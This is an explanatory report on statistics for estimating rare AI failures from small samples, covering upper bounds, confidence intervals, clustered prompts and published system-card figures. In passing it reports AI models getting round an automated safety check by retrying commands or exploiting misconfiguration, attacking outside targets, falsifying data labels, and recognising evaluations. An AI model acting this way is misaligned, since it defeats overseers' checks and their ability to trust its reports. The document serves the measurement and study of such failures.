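# Estimating and Reporting Rare AI Failures from Small Samples

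## Defining the failure, the trial and the quantity to estimate

An AI evaluation is a test in which people run a system on a set of inputs, score the outputs, and use the scores to judge how the system will behave elsewhere. Developers of large language models run evaluations before a release and publish many of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Some failures occur often enough to count, but others may happen once in thousands or millions of uses, such as a chatbot giving working instructions for a poison or a coding agent deleting a directory that nobody asked it to touch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An evaluation of that size can easily miss a failure that users will encounter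 soon after release.

Suppose a model fails on one response in 1,000, and an evaluator collects 500 independent responses and reports the share that failed. The chance that none fails is 0.999^500, or about 61%. There is about a 30% chance that exactly one fails, in which case the evaluator reports 0.2%, double the true rate. In the remaining 9% of cases, two or more fail and the reported rate is at least 0.4%. The average of the reported rates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the true rate of 0.1%, even though no single evaluation of 500 responses can produce that figure and the most common result is zero.

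Whether the observed share is biased depends on the definition of bias. Statisticians usually mean the gap between the true value and the average estimate, and here that gap is zero. Jones and colleagues instead compare the true value with the median estimate when they remark that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. By that standard the observed share does badly, since it is too low in 61% of evaluations. Both definitions are defensible, but an evaluator runs only one evaluation, so the median is the better guide to the result they will usually get. Small-sample bias is a systematic gap between the true value and the typical estimate, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. With 5,000 trials of the same model, fewer than 1% of evaluations produce no failures, and the estimate is too low 44% of the time.

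Variance measures how much an estimate scatters from one evaluation to the next. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.14 percentage points in the 500-trial example, which is larger than the 0.1% rate under study. A confidence interval is a range calculated from that scatter, using a rule that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated evaluations, usually 95%. For 50 failures in 1,000 trials, the textbook rule gives roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. For no failures in 500 trials, the same rule gives an absurd range of 0% to 0%, so evaluators need a different kind of upper confidence bound.

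### Trials, rates and severity

A trial is one scored run of the system, such as one response, one conversation or one agent task. The failure rate is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution of inputs ends in a defined failure.

Failures also differ in severity, which an evaluator can measure with a score where higher means worse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, study runaway resource use, and one of their scores is the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generates in reply to a prompt. An evaluator can fix a threshold in advance and estimate the exceedance rate, the share of trials that score above it. Or the evaluator can fix a small share and estimate an upper quantile, the score that only that share of trials exceeds. Suppose 10,000 agent tasks are scored by the number of files wrongly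 deleted. If 30 tasks lose more than 100 files, the observed exceedance rate at 100 is 0.3%. If ten tasks lose more than 400 files and the next-worst loses exactly 400, the observed 99.9% quantile is 400.

A failure rate and a severity quantile can give quite different impressions of the same data. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran parts of its own employees' coding-agent work with the new model and had an automated monitor grade the severity of the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 occurred at a rate of 0.01%, and level 4 never occurred. The 99.9% quantile is therefore level 2 or below, and an evaluator who reported only that quantile would leave out every level-3 event.

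Evaluators often sort trials by a covariate, a property such as task length, date, language or model version. A bin is the set of trials whose covariate falls in one range or category. For example, 500 agent tasks might divide into 400 that take a person under ten minutes, 80 that take between ten minutes and an hour, and 20 that take longer. Each bin has its own failure rate and a smaller sample from which to estimate it.

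### The unit, the failure and the inputs

The estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants to know, and the estimate is the number computed from the data. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are flawed, even apart from sampling error, because the numbers being compared estimate different estimands. Running more trials does not correct this mismatch.

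The unit of a trial is easy to get wrong. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, yet its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The newer model makes more claims per response. Per-claim and per-response reports would both be accurate, but they would give readers rather different ideas of the improvement. The rate per message can also differ from the rate per conversation. If every conversation has ten messages and 1% of messages break a policy, then 10% of conversations contain a violation when the bad messages are spread one to a conversation, but only 1% do when they fill whole conversations.

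The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a grader with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and count a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher. A cutoff of 0.5 could raise their rates but not lower them. A loose definition can also count acceptable responses as failures. OpenAI's score for hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the company traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permissible. The earlier study had reported its highest attack success rate, above 80%, in this category.

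A failure rate also depends on how the inputs are chosen. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sample users' turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, and let an unreleased model write the next reply. Their rates therefore refer to something close to ordinary use, but only part of it, because they leave out enterprise accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. Eshra and colleagues instead generate artificial prompts with a mathematical procedure, and ask readers to treat the resulting probabilities as "controlled reference measures" rather than claims about deployment.

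A fixed list of questions can be used to estimate two quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The underlying guide is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions are themselves a sample, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone studying rare failures in use nearly always needs to estimate performance on the wider population.

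### The average, the tail and the worst case in N uses

An average failure rate answers the question of how many failures to expect. A rate of one in a million over a million uses means one expected failure. It does not mean that a failure is certain. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p, the chance that N independent uses all go well is (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one failure is

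1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and N at a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The other 37% of deployments see no failure, and about 26% see two or more. Angell and colleagues work through the same case in a footnote and give the result as approximately 1, which is the expected number of failures. Multiplying N by p approximates the chance of a failure only while the product is small. At 10,000 uses it gives 1%, which is correct to the first decimal place, but at a million it gives 100% instead of 63%. The chance reaches 95% at about three million uses.

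The formula applies at any scale. A person who reads 20 responses a day from a model that fails once in 1,000 responses has about a 45% chance of seeing a failure within a month. The formula also gives the chance that a failure appears during an evaluation. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; by the formula, the chance is about 10%.

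The chance of seeing any failure depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose the same one-in-a-million average came from bursts of 100 failures, each set off by one faulty update to a tool that many users share. A million uses would still produce one failure on average, but they would contain only a hundredth of a burst on average, so the chance of seeing any failure would drop to about 1%. Whether the bursty system is safer depends on whether a hundred failures at once do more harm than a hundred scattered ones.

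When severity matters, the worst case in N uses depends on the upper quantiles of the severity distribution. In 1,000 independent uses, there is a 63% chance that at least one outcome exceeds the 99.9% quantile (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). The worst outcome tends to get worse as N grows, even if the system never changes, so a statement about the worst case is incomplete without N.

### Rare across inputs or rare across outputs

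Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A failure can therefore be rare in two ways. A patchy model might fail every time on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest, while a noisy model might fail on one response in 1,000 whatever the query. Both have the same failure rate, so an evaluator who gives either model 1,000 different queries, once each, has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure and cannot tell from the results which model it is.

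If the evaluator instead picks one query and runs it 1,000 times, the noisy model again shows at least one failure 63% of the time. The patchy model shows no failures on 999 queries out of 1,000 and fails on every run of the remaining one. Repeating a few queries is therefore a poor way to estimate a patchy model's average failure rate, however many runs there are in total, but it is the right way to measure how dependable a model is on one particular query. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query produces the failure when the model answers it repeatedly. It is 0.001 for every query to the noisy model and either 0 or 1 for every query to the patchy one.

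Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities for forecasting and define three measures of risk from them. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single response, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each query can have its own probability. Over 1,000 randomly drawn queries, the patchy and noisy models have the same average aggregate risk, 63%. With the threshold at one half, the patchy model's behavior frequency is 0.1% and the noisy model's is zero. A developer could hope to find and block the queries that make the patchy model fail, but this would not work for the noisy model because no particular queries cause its failures.

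Real models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the safeguards. With one response per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses per request, it had done so at least once on 74.0%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. A test with one response per request would have made the three models look about equally safe. Part of the increase may come from a change of setting, because the single responses used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, and the repeated ones used ordinary random sampling. That change can hardly explain all of the increase, since the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as samples accumulated under one unchanged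 setting.

Eshra and colleagues deliberately use greedy decoding throughout, so that each prompt has one fixed response and their probabilities describe rarity across inputs alone. When results vary both between questions and between runs of the same question, an evaluator can estimate the two kinds of variation separately by running many questions several times each. In a NIST example from ordinary capability testing, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both a task about tables of data and a task about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions than on the fallacy task.

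### Success rates on chosen prompts

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to expose its failures, and its usual statistic is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of goals) that succeed. The red team picks prompts that seem likely to work, so this rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model and does not measure how often the system fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs under the model's own output distribution.

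Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how large the gap can be. They compare how often GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic with its results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave.

| Category | Production rate per 100,000 responses | Unsafe share on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
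| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |

No single constant converts the failure rate on Challenging Prompts into the rate in production. The test rate is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and over 1,200 times for violence, and in the other two categories the test shows no failures although production has some. The test also ranks the categories incorrectly. Where a production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, Challenging Prompts got the direction right in only 7 of 13 cases, against 12 of 13 for simulated deployment. These are OpenAI's figures about its own products, based on labels from its own automated graders, but they are unfavourable to the company's established tests. Its GPT-5.5 card warns that error rates on these prompts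 "are not representative of average production traffic".

Another problem with attack success rates is that many count a goal as met if any one of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a study that credited a new attack with 89% success and an older one with 31%. The new attack had 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed, while the older one had only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% of plain harmful requests, with no attack, succeeded at least once when sampled 50 times each at a setting that makes the output more random. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31% from one response each, with a different grader.

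Red teaming is still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much of it serves as an existence proof, and one reproducible failure shows that the system can fail in that way. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists what is needed to infer behavior in use from test results: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment inputs, and grounds for thinking that good results extend beyond the test items. A red team's chosen prompts are, by design, unrepresentative of deployment inputs.

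The same caution applies to reassuring results on chosen scenarios. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time. That is strong evidence of a difference on these scenarios. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added to its discussion of alignment testing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even within one setting, a result of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials. No failures in 50 runs and no failures in 5,000 are both 0%, but the highest plausible failure rate is about a hundred times greater with 50 runs.

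## Estimating a failure rate from few or no observed failures

Evaluators who look for rare failures often find none. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write safer code for checking a secret token. A plain equality test can leak the secret through its running time, so the fine-tuning taught the model to use a constant-time comparison instead. In 2,000 rollouts (sampled runs, or trials) per model, the original and fine-tuned models typically both show no failures. These results limit how high each model's failure rate could plausibly be, but they don't establish either rate or whether the fine-tuning helped.

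### The rule of three

The chance of no failures in n independent trials, (1 − p)^n, falls as the failure rate p grows. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 2,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.15% (the exact value is 0.1497%), and no failures in 200 gives 1.5% (the exact value is 1.487%). The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact value, and even at 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact 13.9%.

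A bound of 0.15% still allows 1,500 failures in a million uses. The bound depends on independent trials and on a grader that catches every failure, and it often has to be corrected for violations of either condition.

As with a confidence interval, the 95% refers to repeated evaluations. If a model's true failure rate were 0.16%, about 4% of 2,000-trial evaluations would find no failures and report a bound that is too low. Saying that this particular model has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.15% of the time requires a prior, a view of which rates were likely before the test. If the evaluator treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test, the Bayesian bound after n trials without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is also about 0.15% for 2,000 trials. But few people would think a 50% failure rate as likely as a 0.1% rate in a model that a developer is about to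 release. Someone with good reason to expect a rate below one in a million would learn almost nothing from 2,000 trials without a failure, while the rule of three would still give 0.15%.

The constant 3 depends on the confidence level and rises to 4.6 for 99% confidence. If an evaluator finds no failures in any of ten categories and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, they can allow each bound a 0.5% chance of error and use 5.3/n.

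Some authors use 3.7/n instead of 3/n as the upper limit for 95% confidence after zero failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Its upper limit after zero failures is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α at 5%, that limit is 0.18% for 2,000 trials without a failure. The limit is higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval allots half of the 5% to errors at its lower end. After zero failures the lower end is 0%, which cannot be too high, so that half goes unused.

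Either convention is fine if the evaluator picks it before seeing the results. An evaluator who uses 3/n after seeing no failures and a two-sided interval after any other result can miss the true rate up to 7.5% of the time while claiming a 5% error rate.

### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval, known as the normal approximation, has zero width when no failures are observed because it estimates sampling variation from the observed failure rate, p̂. The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of trials, and the term after ± is zero when p̂ is zero. If a model fails on average once in 1,000 responses, 61% of 500-trial evaluations will observe no failures, so the nominal 95% interval will contain the true rate only 39% of the time.

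Three other intervals avoid the collapse.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the spread separately for each candidate rate. It therefore has a sensible width even at zero failures, when its upper limit is about 3.84/n. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a prior that favours rates near 0% and 100%, updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

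The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's card for the model reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. To show how much the choice of method matters, the table gives 95% intervals for 2 of 500 and for 0 of 500. The last three columns show each method's coverage, which is the share of 500-trial evaluations whose interval would contain the true rate, calculated from the binomial distribution.

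| Interval | 2 of 500 | 0 of 500 | Coverage at a true rate of 0.035% | At 0.1% | At 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0% to 0% | 16% | 39% | 80% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.05% to 1.44% | 0% to 0.74% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Wilson | 0.11% to 1.45% | 0% to 0.76% | 84% | 91% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.08% to 1.28% | 0% to 0.50% | 99% | 99% | 92% |

Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. The price is an interval that is usually wider than it needs to be.

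Wilson and Jeffreys intervals both miss the true failure rate too often at some rates, but in opposite directions. If the true rate is 0.035%, a single failure in 500 trials puts the Wilson interval's lower limit just above it, so the interval overstates the danger. If the true rate is 0.6%, about 5% of 500-trial evaluations find no failures, and the Jeffreys interval's upper limit is then only 0.50%. That understates the danger, which is the worse error in a safety claim.

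The problem is worse for a one-sided upper bound. After zero failures, the 95% Jeffreys bound is about 1.9/n, or 0.096% for 2,000 trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, 13.5% of evaluations with 2,000 trials will have no failures, and the bound will be below the true rate in all of them. Unless the evaluator can defend the prior, Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for claiming that a failure rate is low.

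Researchers studying language models have not settled on one method. Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson at 99% confidence. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals when sampling directly from a small model trained on children's stories. It also warns that direct sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of zero if an event is improbable enough. Changing the interval does not solve this problem, because all three methods give a lower limit at or very near 0% when the estimate is zero.

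The upper limit can also rise temporarily as more data come in. Nazeri and colleagues plot the interval for one prompt as responses accumulate, and it jumps when harmful responses appear. If the first failure came on trial 500, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit would rise from 0.74% to 1.11%. The number of trials should be fixed in advance, because an evaluator who may stop at any time will be tempted to stop just before such a jump, or to continue after one until the limit looks better.

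### Planning the number of trials

The equation behind the rule of three can also be solved for n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an evaluator needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One failure in 30,000 trials still leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400.

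Precision depends mainly on the number of failures observed. In n trials with failure rate p, the expected number of failures is np and the standard deviation of the count is about √(np), so the relative standard error (the standard error as a share of the rate itself) is about 1/√(np). A relative standard error of 20% requires 25 expected failures. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, that means 250,000 trials, and reaching 10% takes a million. Reichherzer and colleagues note that the number of trials needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. In their token-checking example, they needed roughly 350,000 rollouts to show by direct counting that the fine-tuned model failed less often than the original. Some methods need far fewer trials but require additional access or assumptions.

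Comparing two versions of a system is harder still. Suppose a developer hopes that an update has halved a failure rate p, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change with a conventional two-sided 5% test. Each version then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + p/2) / (p/2)² ≈ 47/p

trials. The first factor combines the test's 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection, the second adds the variances of the two counts, and the denominator is the squared difference between the rates. At 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 470,000 trials of each version and should expect around 47 failures from the old one and 24 from the new.

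OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol was large enough by this standard. OpenAI ran both models on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using the kind of severity test it had used for GPT-5.5. The automated monitor rated 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's at severity 3 or higher, a reduction of 53%. At Sol's rate of 0.135%, the formula gives a required sample of about 35,000 tasks per model. If the two counts were independent, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 30% to 69%. Because both models worked on the same tasks, a better analysis would compare them task by task, which requires knowing on how many tasks the monitor flagged both models.

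At lower rates, even large samples can be too small to distinguish two versions of a model. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write safer file-conversion code and counted how often its functions worked but failed a security test. This happened in 25 of 5,824 completions after six training steps, 5 of 50,000 after eight, and 8 of 100,000 after nine. The rate clearly fell between steps six and eight, but it is unclear whether the ninth step made any difference. The observed rates at eight and nine steps are 0.010% and 0.008%, with Clopper–Pearson intervals of 0.003% to 0.023% and 0.003% to 0.016%.

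Evaluators may also need to see a failure several times before they recognise it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues planned an audit for new kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations and assumed that it would reliably detect any kind with at least ten examples in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each kind could have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate that met this standard was 0.00286%, or about 20 expected occurrences. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, nearly seven times lower, but at that rate the sample has a 95% chance of containing just one or more examples, not ten. Their results give little evidence about whether auditors would always notice a pattern with ten examples, because the only new kind they knew of across the releases they studied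 was fairly common.

### Smoothed zero counts

Zero counts are awkward for anyone who wants to divide by a rate or take its logarithm. A common remedy is to add half a failure and half a success, which turns k failures in n trials into an estimate of

(k + 1/2) / (n + 1).

This is the average rate under the Jeffreys posterior. Williams and colleagues use it so they can state every forecasting error as a ratio. They prefer it to Laplace smoothing, (k + 1)/(n + 2), because it adds half as many invented observations.

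After zero failures, the smoothed estimate depends only on the sample size. It is 0.98% for 0 of 50 and 0.01% for 0 of 5,000. A reader who sees only these estimates would conclude that one system fails a hundred times as often as the other, though neither system failed in testing. Suppose both evaluations tested the same model, with a true failure rate of 0.01%. The smaller evaluation would produce no failures 99.5% of the time and the larger one 61% of the time, so about 60% of such pairs would show this hundredfold gap. Laplace smoothing produces a similar gap, with estimates of 1.9% and 0.02%.

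The upper bounds for these two evaluations, 5.8% and 0.06%, also differ by a factor of about 100, but a reader who knows they are upper bounds can see that both allow a true rate of 0.01%. A smoothed estimate looks like a measurement, with nothing to indicate that the true rate could be much lower. If a developer runs more tests on each new model than on the last and finds no failures, the smoothed estimates will fall steadily even if the models are identical.

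Smoothing can also raise an estimate considerably when failures are few. For a model that fails once in 1,000 responses, the smoothed rate from 500 trials averages 0.2%, double the true rate. If those trials contain no failures, the smoothed rate is 0.0998%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the formula adds half a failure and such a model produces half a failure per 500 trials on average. With larger counts the adjustment is harmless. For 170 failures in 100,000 trials, it raises the estimate from 0.17% to 0.1705%.

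A smoothed zero can add very little information to a forecast, as one of Williams and colleagues' baselines shows. They fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to three earlier models' production rates and results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, then used it to predict production rates from test results. In the extremism category, all three models had produced no unsafe responses in the test. Their smoothed test rates could therefore differ only if the number of prompts differed, so the line was not based on any real variation in test performance. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 0.1 violations per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 4.6. Smoothing made the calculation possible, but it would have been more accurate to report that the test could not support a forecast for extremism.

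### Published zero and near-zero rates

Reichherzer and colleagues cite three published results as examples of direct counting. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found no misgrading by their anti-scheming version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. The third result is a rate of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra in a test of whether it would get round a safety check. The table adds other counts from the Astra card and gives a one-sided 95% upper bound for each, assuming that the trials are independent and the labels are correct.

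| Result | Failures and trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1: responses flagged for deception | about 170 of 100,000 | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| o4-mini, anti-scheming version: misgrading | 0 of 2,800 | 0% | 0.11% |
| Astra: attempts to get round the safety check | 0 of an unstated number | 0.0% | unknown |
| Astra: false data labels, baseline runs | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
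| Astra: false data labels, harms explained | 0 of 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |
| Astra: coding tasks flagged at severity 3 or higher | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
| Astra: coding tasks flagged at severity 4 | 0 of 54,218 | 0% | 0.0055% |

Sampling error is a minor concern for the o1 figure, which is based on about 170 flags and has a relative standard error of around 8%. Mistakes by the monitor could easily matter more. The o4-mini result is much less precise, because a model that misgraded once in 935 rollouts on average would still have a 5% chance of showing no misgrading in the sample.

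The false-label counts come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, a rate high enough for 100 runs to show that the behavior was common. Astra's rate was so much lower that Apollo needed thousands of runs to measure it. Astra falsified labels in 17 of the 10,000 baseline runs and in none of the 20,000 control runs, in which the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. If the explanation made no difference, the chance that all 17 failures would fall among the baseline runs is about one in 130 million.

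But Apollo does not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples. An upper bound of 0.015% applies to runs like those in the test, and more such runs would not show how Astra behaves when it has no reason to suspect it is being tested.

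The remaining Astra result concerns Auto-review, a safety check in OpenAI's Codex coding tool in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. Each rollout began just after Auto-review had refused a request. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of rollouts, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. Astra made no attempts. The text of the card's alignment section does not give the number of rollouts, so a reader cannot calculate the upper bound on Astra's failure rate.

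Sol exploited the configuration in 0.3% of rollouts. If that figure is a simple share, Sol had at least 286 rollouts, because one case in any smaller number would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had at least as many, the upper bound on its rate is at most about 1.04%, which is low enough to show an improvement on Sol's 5% but not on its 0.3%.

OpenAI also gives no trial counts beside the card's results on simulated workplace tasks. It tested Astra with and without a policy that told it when to ask for the user's approval. The rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. If there were 300 tasks in each condition, the difference is one event and could easily be chance. If there were 10,000, there were about 30 events with the policy and at most a few without it, and OpenAI would have good reason to investigate whether the policy was causing disruptions.

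## Correcting the count for repeated prompts and grader errors

Binomial bounds assume independent trials and correct labels, and many evaluations meet neither assumption. Evaluators often sample the same prompt many times, and they usually have a model grade the responses because 50,000 are too many for people to read. Either practice can make a bound wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How much repeated samples are worth

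Suppose an evaluator writes 100 prompts and samples 100 responses to each. Responses to the same prompt tend to fail or succeed together, so these 10,000 responses give a less precise estimate of the failure rate across all such prompts than 10,000 responses to different prompts would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if the model fails equally often on every prompt and 1 if it always fails on some prompts and never on others. If the model fails a tenth of the time on 3% of prompts and never on the rest, ρ is about 0.1.

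The total number of failures among m responses to one prompt has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. Compared with independent trials, the variance is therefore larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With 100 samples per prompt and ρ at 0.1, it is 10.9. Dividing 10,000 by 10.9 gives an effective sample size of about 917, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information.

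More samples from the same prompts add little. With 100 prompts at this ρ, the effective sample size can't exceed 100/ρ, or 1,000 independent trials, no matter how many responses are drawn. Drawing 10,000 responses from 1,000 prompts instead, ten per prompt, raises the effective sample size to about 5,260.

If none of the 10,000 responses fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% for independent trials, 0.33% for 917 effective trials and 3% if ρ is 1. The evaluator can't use the data to choose among these bounds, because a sample without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier version or a similar failure, or report the bound for several values of ρ.

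### When two prompts produce all the failures

Suppose two of the 100 prompts produce ten failures each and the other 98 produce none. The observed rate is 0.2%. Treating all responses as independent gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.12% to 0.31%, which is far too narrow.

A cluster-robust standard error treats each prompt as one observation. If every prompt has the same number of samples, the evaluator calculates each prompt's failure rate, takes the standard deviation of those 100 rates and divides it by √100. The result is 0.14 percentage points, about three times the figure for independent trials. But the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, and its width depends almost entirely on two prompts. The method assumes the average is roughly normally distributed, which requires failures on many prompts.

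Resampling whole prompts, known as the cluster bootstrap, avoids negative rates. A program draws 100 prompts from the original list with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, recalculates the failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates runs from 0% to 0.5%. About 13% of the resamples leave out both failing prompts, and none can contain a prompt with a higher failure rate than those on the original list.

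Both methods are unreliable if the sample happens to include none of the prompts that can fail. If 2% of all prompts fail a tenth of the time, 13% of evaluations with 100 prompts will include none of them, and both intervals will shrink to 0%.

A cruder check counts prompts instead of responses. Two failing prompts out of 100 give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.2% to 7.0% for the share of prompts that fail at a noticeable rate. If such prompts fail 10% of the time on average, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.7%. It could be higher if some prompts that the evaluator never drew fail every time.

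### Models for repeated trials

The beta-binomial model describes both kinds of variation. Each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the number of failures in m responses to that prompt follows a binomial distribution. The average failure rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1).

The beta-binomial model can give a tighter bound, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution of failure probabilities across prompts. For 100 prompts with 100 clean responses each and ρ fixed at 0.1, its upper bound is 0.13%. If instead some prompts fail exactly 10% of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is almost the same but the bound is 0.30%. The beta-binomial bound is lower because the beta distribution spreads the same average failure rate over more prompts, so a sample is less likely to miss all of them.

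When failures come from only two or three prompts, the data can hardly test whether failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution. A beta distribution with a mean of 0.2% and ρ of 0.1 implies that fewer than one prompt in 100,000 fails more than half the time. If one prompt in 1,000 actually failed every time, those prompts alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, yet a sample of 100 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing none of them.

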